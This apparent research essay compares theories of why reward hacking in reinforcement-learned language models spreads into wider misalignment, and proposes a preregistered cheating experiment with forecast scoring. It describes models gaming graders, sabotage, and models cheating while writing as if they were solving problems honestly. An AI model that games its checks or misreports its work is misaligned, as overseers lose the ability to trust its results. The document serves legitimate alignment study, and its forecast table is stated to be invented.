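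A less speculative reason for doubt is that the persona account earned most of its credit on models trained to imitate examples, which makes that credit a poor guide to systems shaped mainly by reward. Marks and colleagues expect that much more post-training could produce goals that don't belong to any character, although they hadn't found their persona account less useful during 2025, when such training grew substantially. Researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk similarly think the Assistant is more likely to be a mixture of existing characters after training to follow instructions than after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The o3 results suggest that such reinforcement learning makes models focus more on the grader.

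### How to compare the theories fairly

A fair comparison would make each theory's supporters commit themselves before anyone trains a model. They would choose an advocate, who would publish the misalignment rates they expect and a result that would count as a loss. The advocates would have to agree on the losing results, but these are reasonable candidates:

| Theory | Losing result |
|---|---|
| Persona | Where cheating spreads, it spreads no more when the instructions forbid it than when they permit it |
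| Shard | Overlap between the computations behind cheating and sabotage, measured before training, doesn't predict how far one leads to the other |
| Training-gaming | Models that learn to cheat are no more influenced by their beliefs about the grader than before |
| Unpredictable generalisation | A forecaster predicts the results for new models clearly better than simple extrapolation does |

The researchers would then use reinforcement learning to train models from at least four families to cheat, since earlier results differed so much between families. The instructions would forbid cheating, permit it or not mention it. Each run needs a matching control run without cheating, like the baselines in the British replication. EleutherAI's collection of coding problems would suit this design because it has 26 kinds of exploit, each with its own flawed checker, and one secure checker that could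 be used for the control runs.

With five runs for each family and instruction, to allow for chance, the experiment would need 60 cheating runs and 60 twins.

The plan should fix in advance any choice that could change the outcome, including the penalty for straying from the original model, the moment of testing, the judge's instructions and the rule for discarding incoherent answers. Golechha and colleagues usually hand-picked which version of each model to test, choosing one from just after cheating peaked. They also found that models trained with the penalty often cheated while writing as if they were solving the problem honestly. The plan should also include questions asked in contexts that resemble the training as well as in ordinary conversation, and commit the researchers to publishing even if they find no wider misalignment.

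The advocates would try to predict results more accurately than a simple extrapolation that uses no theory. For each model family, the extrapolation would use the average rise in misalignment from earlier cheating experiments on that family, or from experiments on all families if that family had none. This would give almost no rise for GPT-OSS 120B and a clear rise for Llama 3.3. A theory that can't do better may still be true, but it hasn't helped anyone predict the result.

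To score the forecasts, the researchers could turn each into a question with a yes-or-no answer, such as whether misalignment will rise at least five points above the no-hack twin. The penalty would be the squared difference between forecast and outcome, as in *Alignment Forecasting*. Here are some invented forecasts for whether permission will at least halve the spread:

| Forecaster | Probability | Penalty if yes | Penalty if no |
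|---|---|---|---|
| Persona advocate | 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| Training-gaming advocate | 40% | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Simple extrapolation | 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 |

The researchers should ask this question only about models in which cheating spreads when it isn't permitted, since otherwise there is no spread to halve. The scoring rule also discourages exaggeration. An advocate who thinks the chance is 60% can expect an average penalty of 0.24 for reporting 60% and 0.33 for reporting 90%.

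The most informative questions would be those on which the theories disagree and earlier experiments give little guidance. Golechha and colleagues' suggestion about character training raises one. If the persona account is right, giving an open model a firmer sense of itself before it learns to cheat should make the cheating spread further. The training-gaming account gives no obvious reason to expect this, and the result can't be forecast by extrapolating from past ones. A persona advocate who gave the prediction a 75% probability would risk a penalty of 0.56, but would earn credit that no rival could easily share if it came true.
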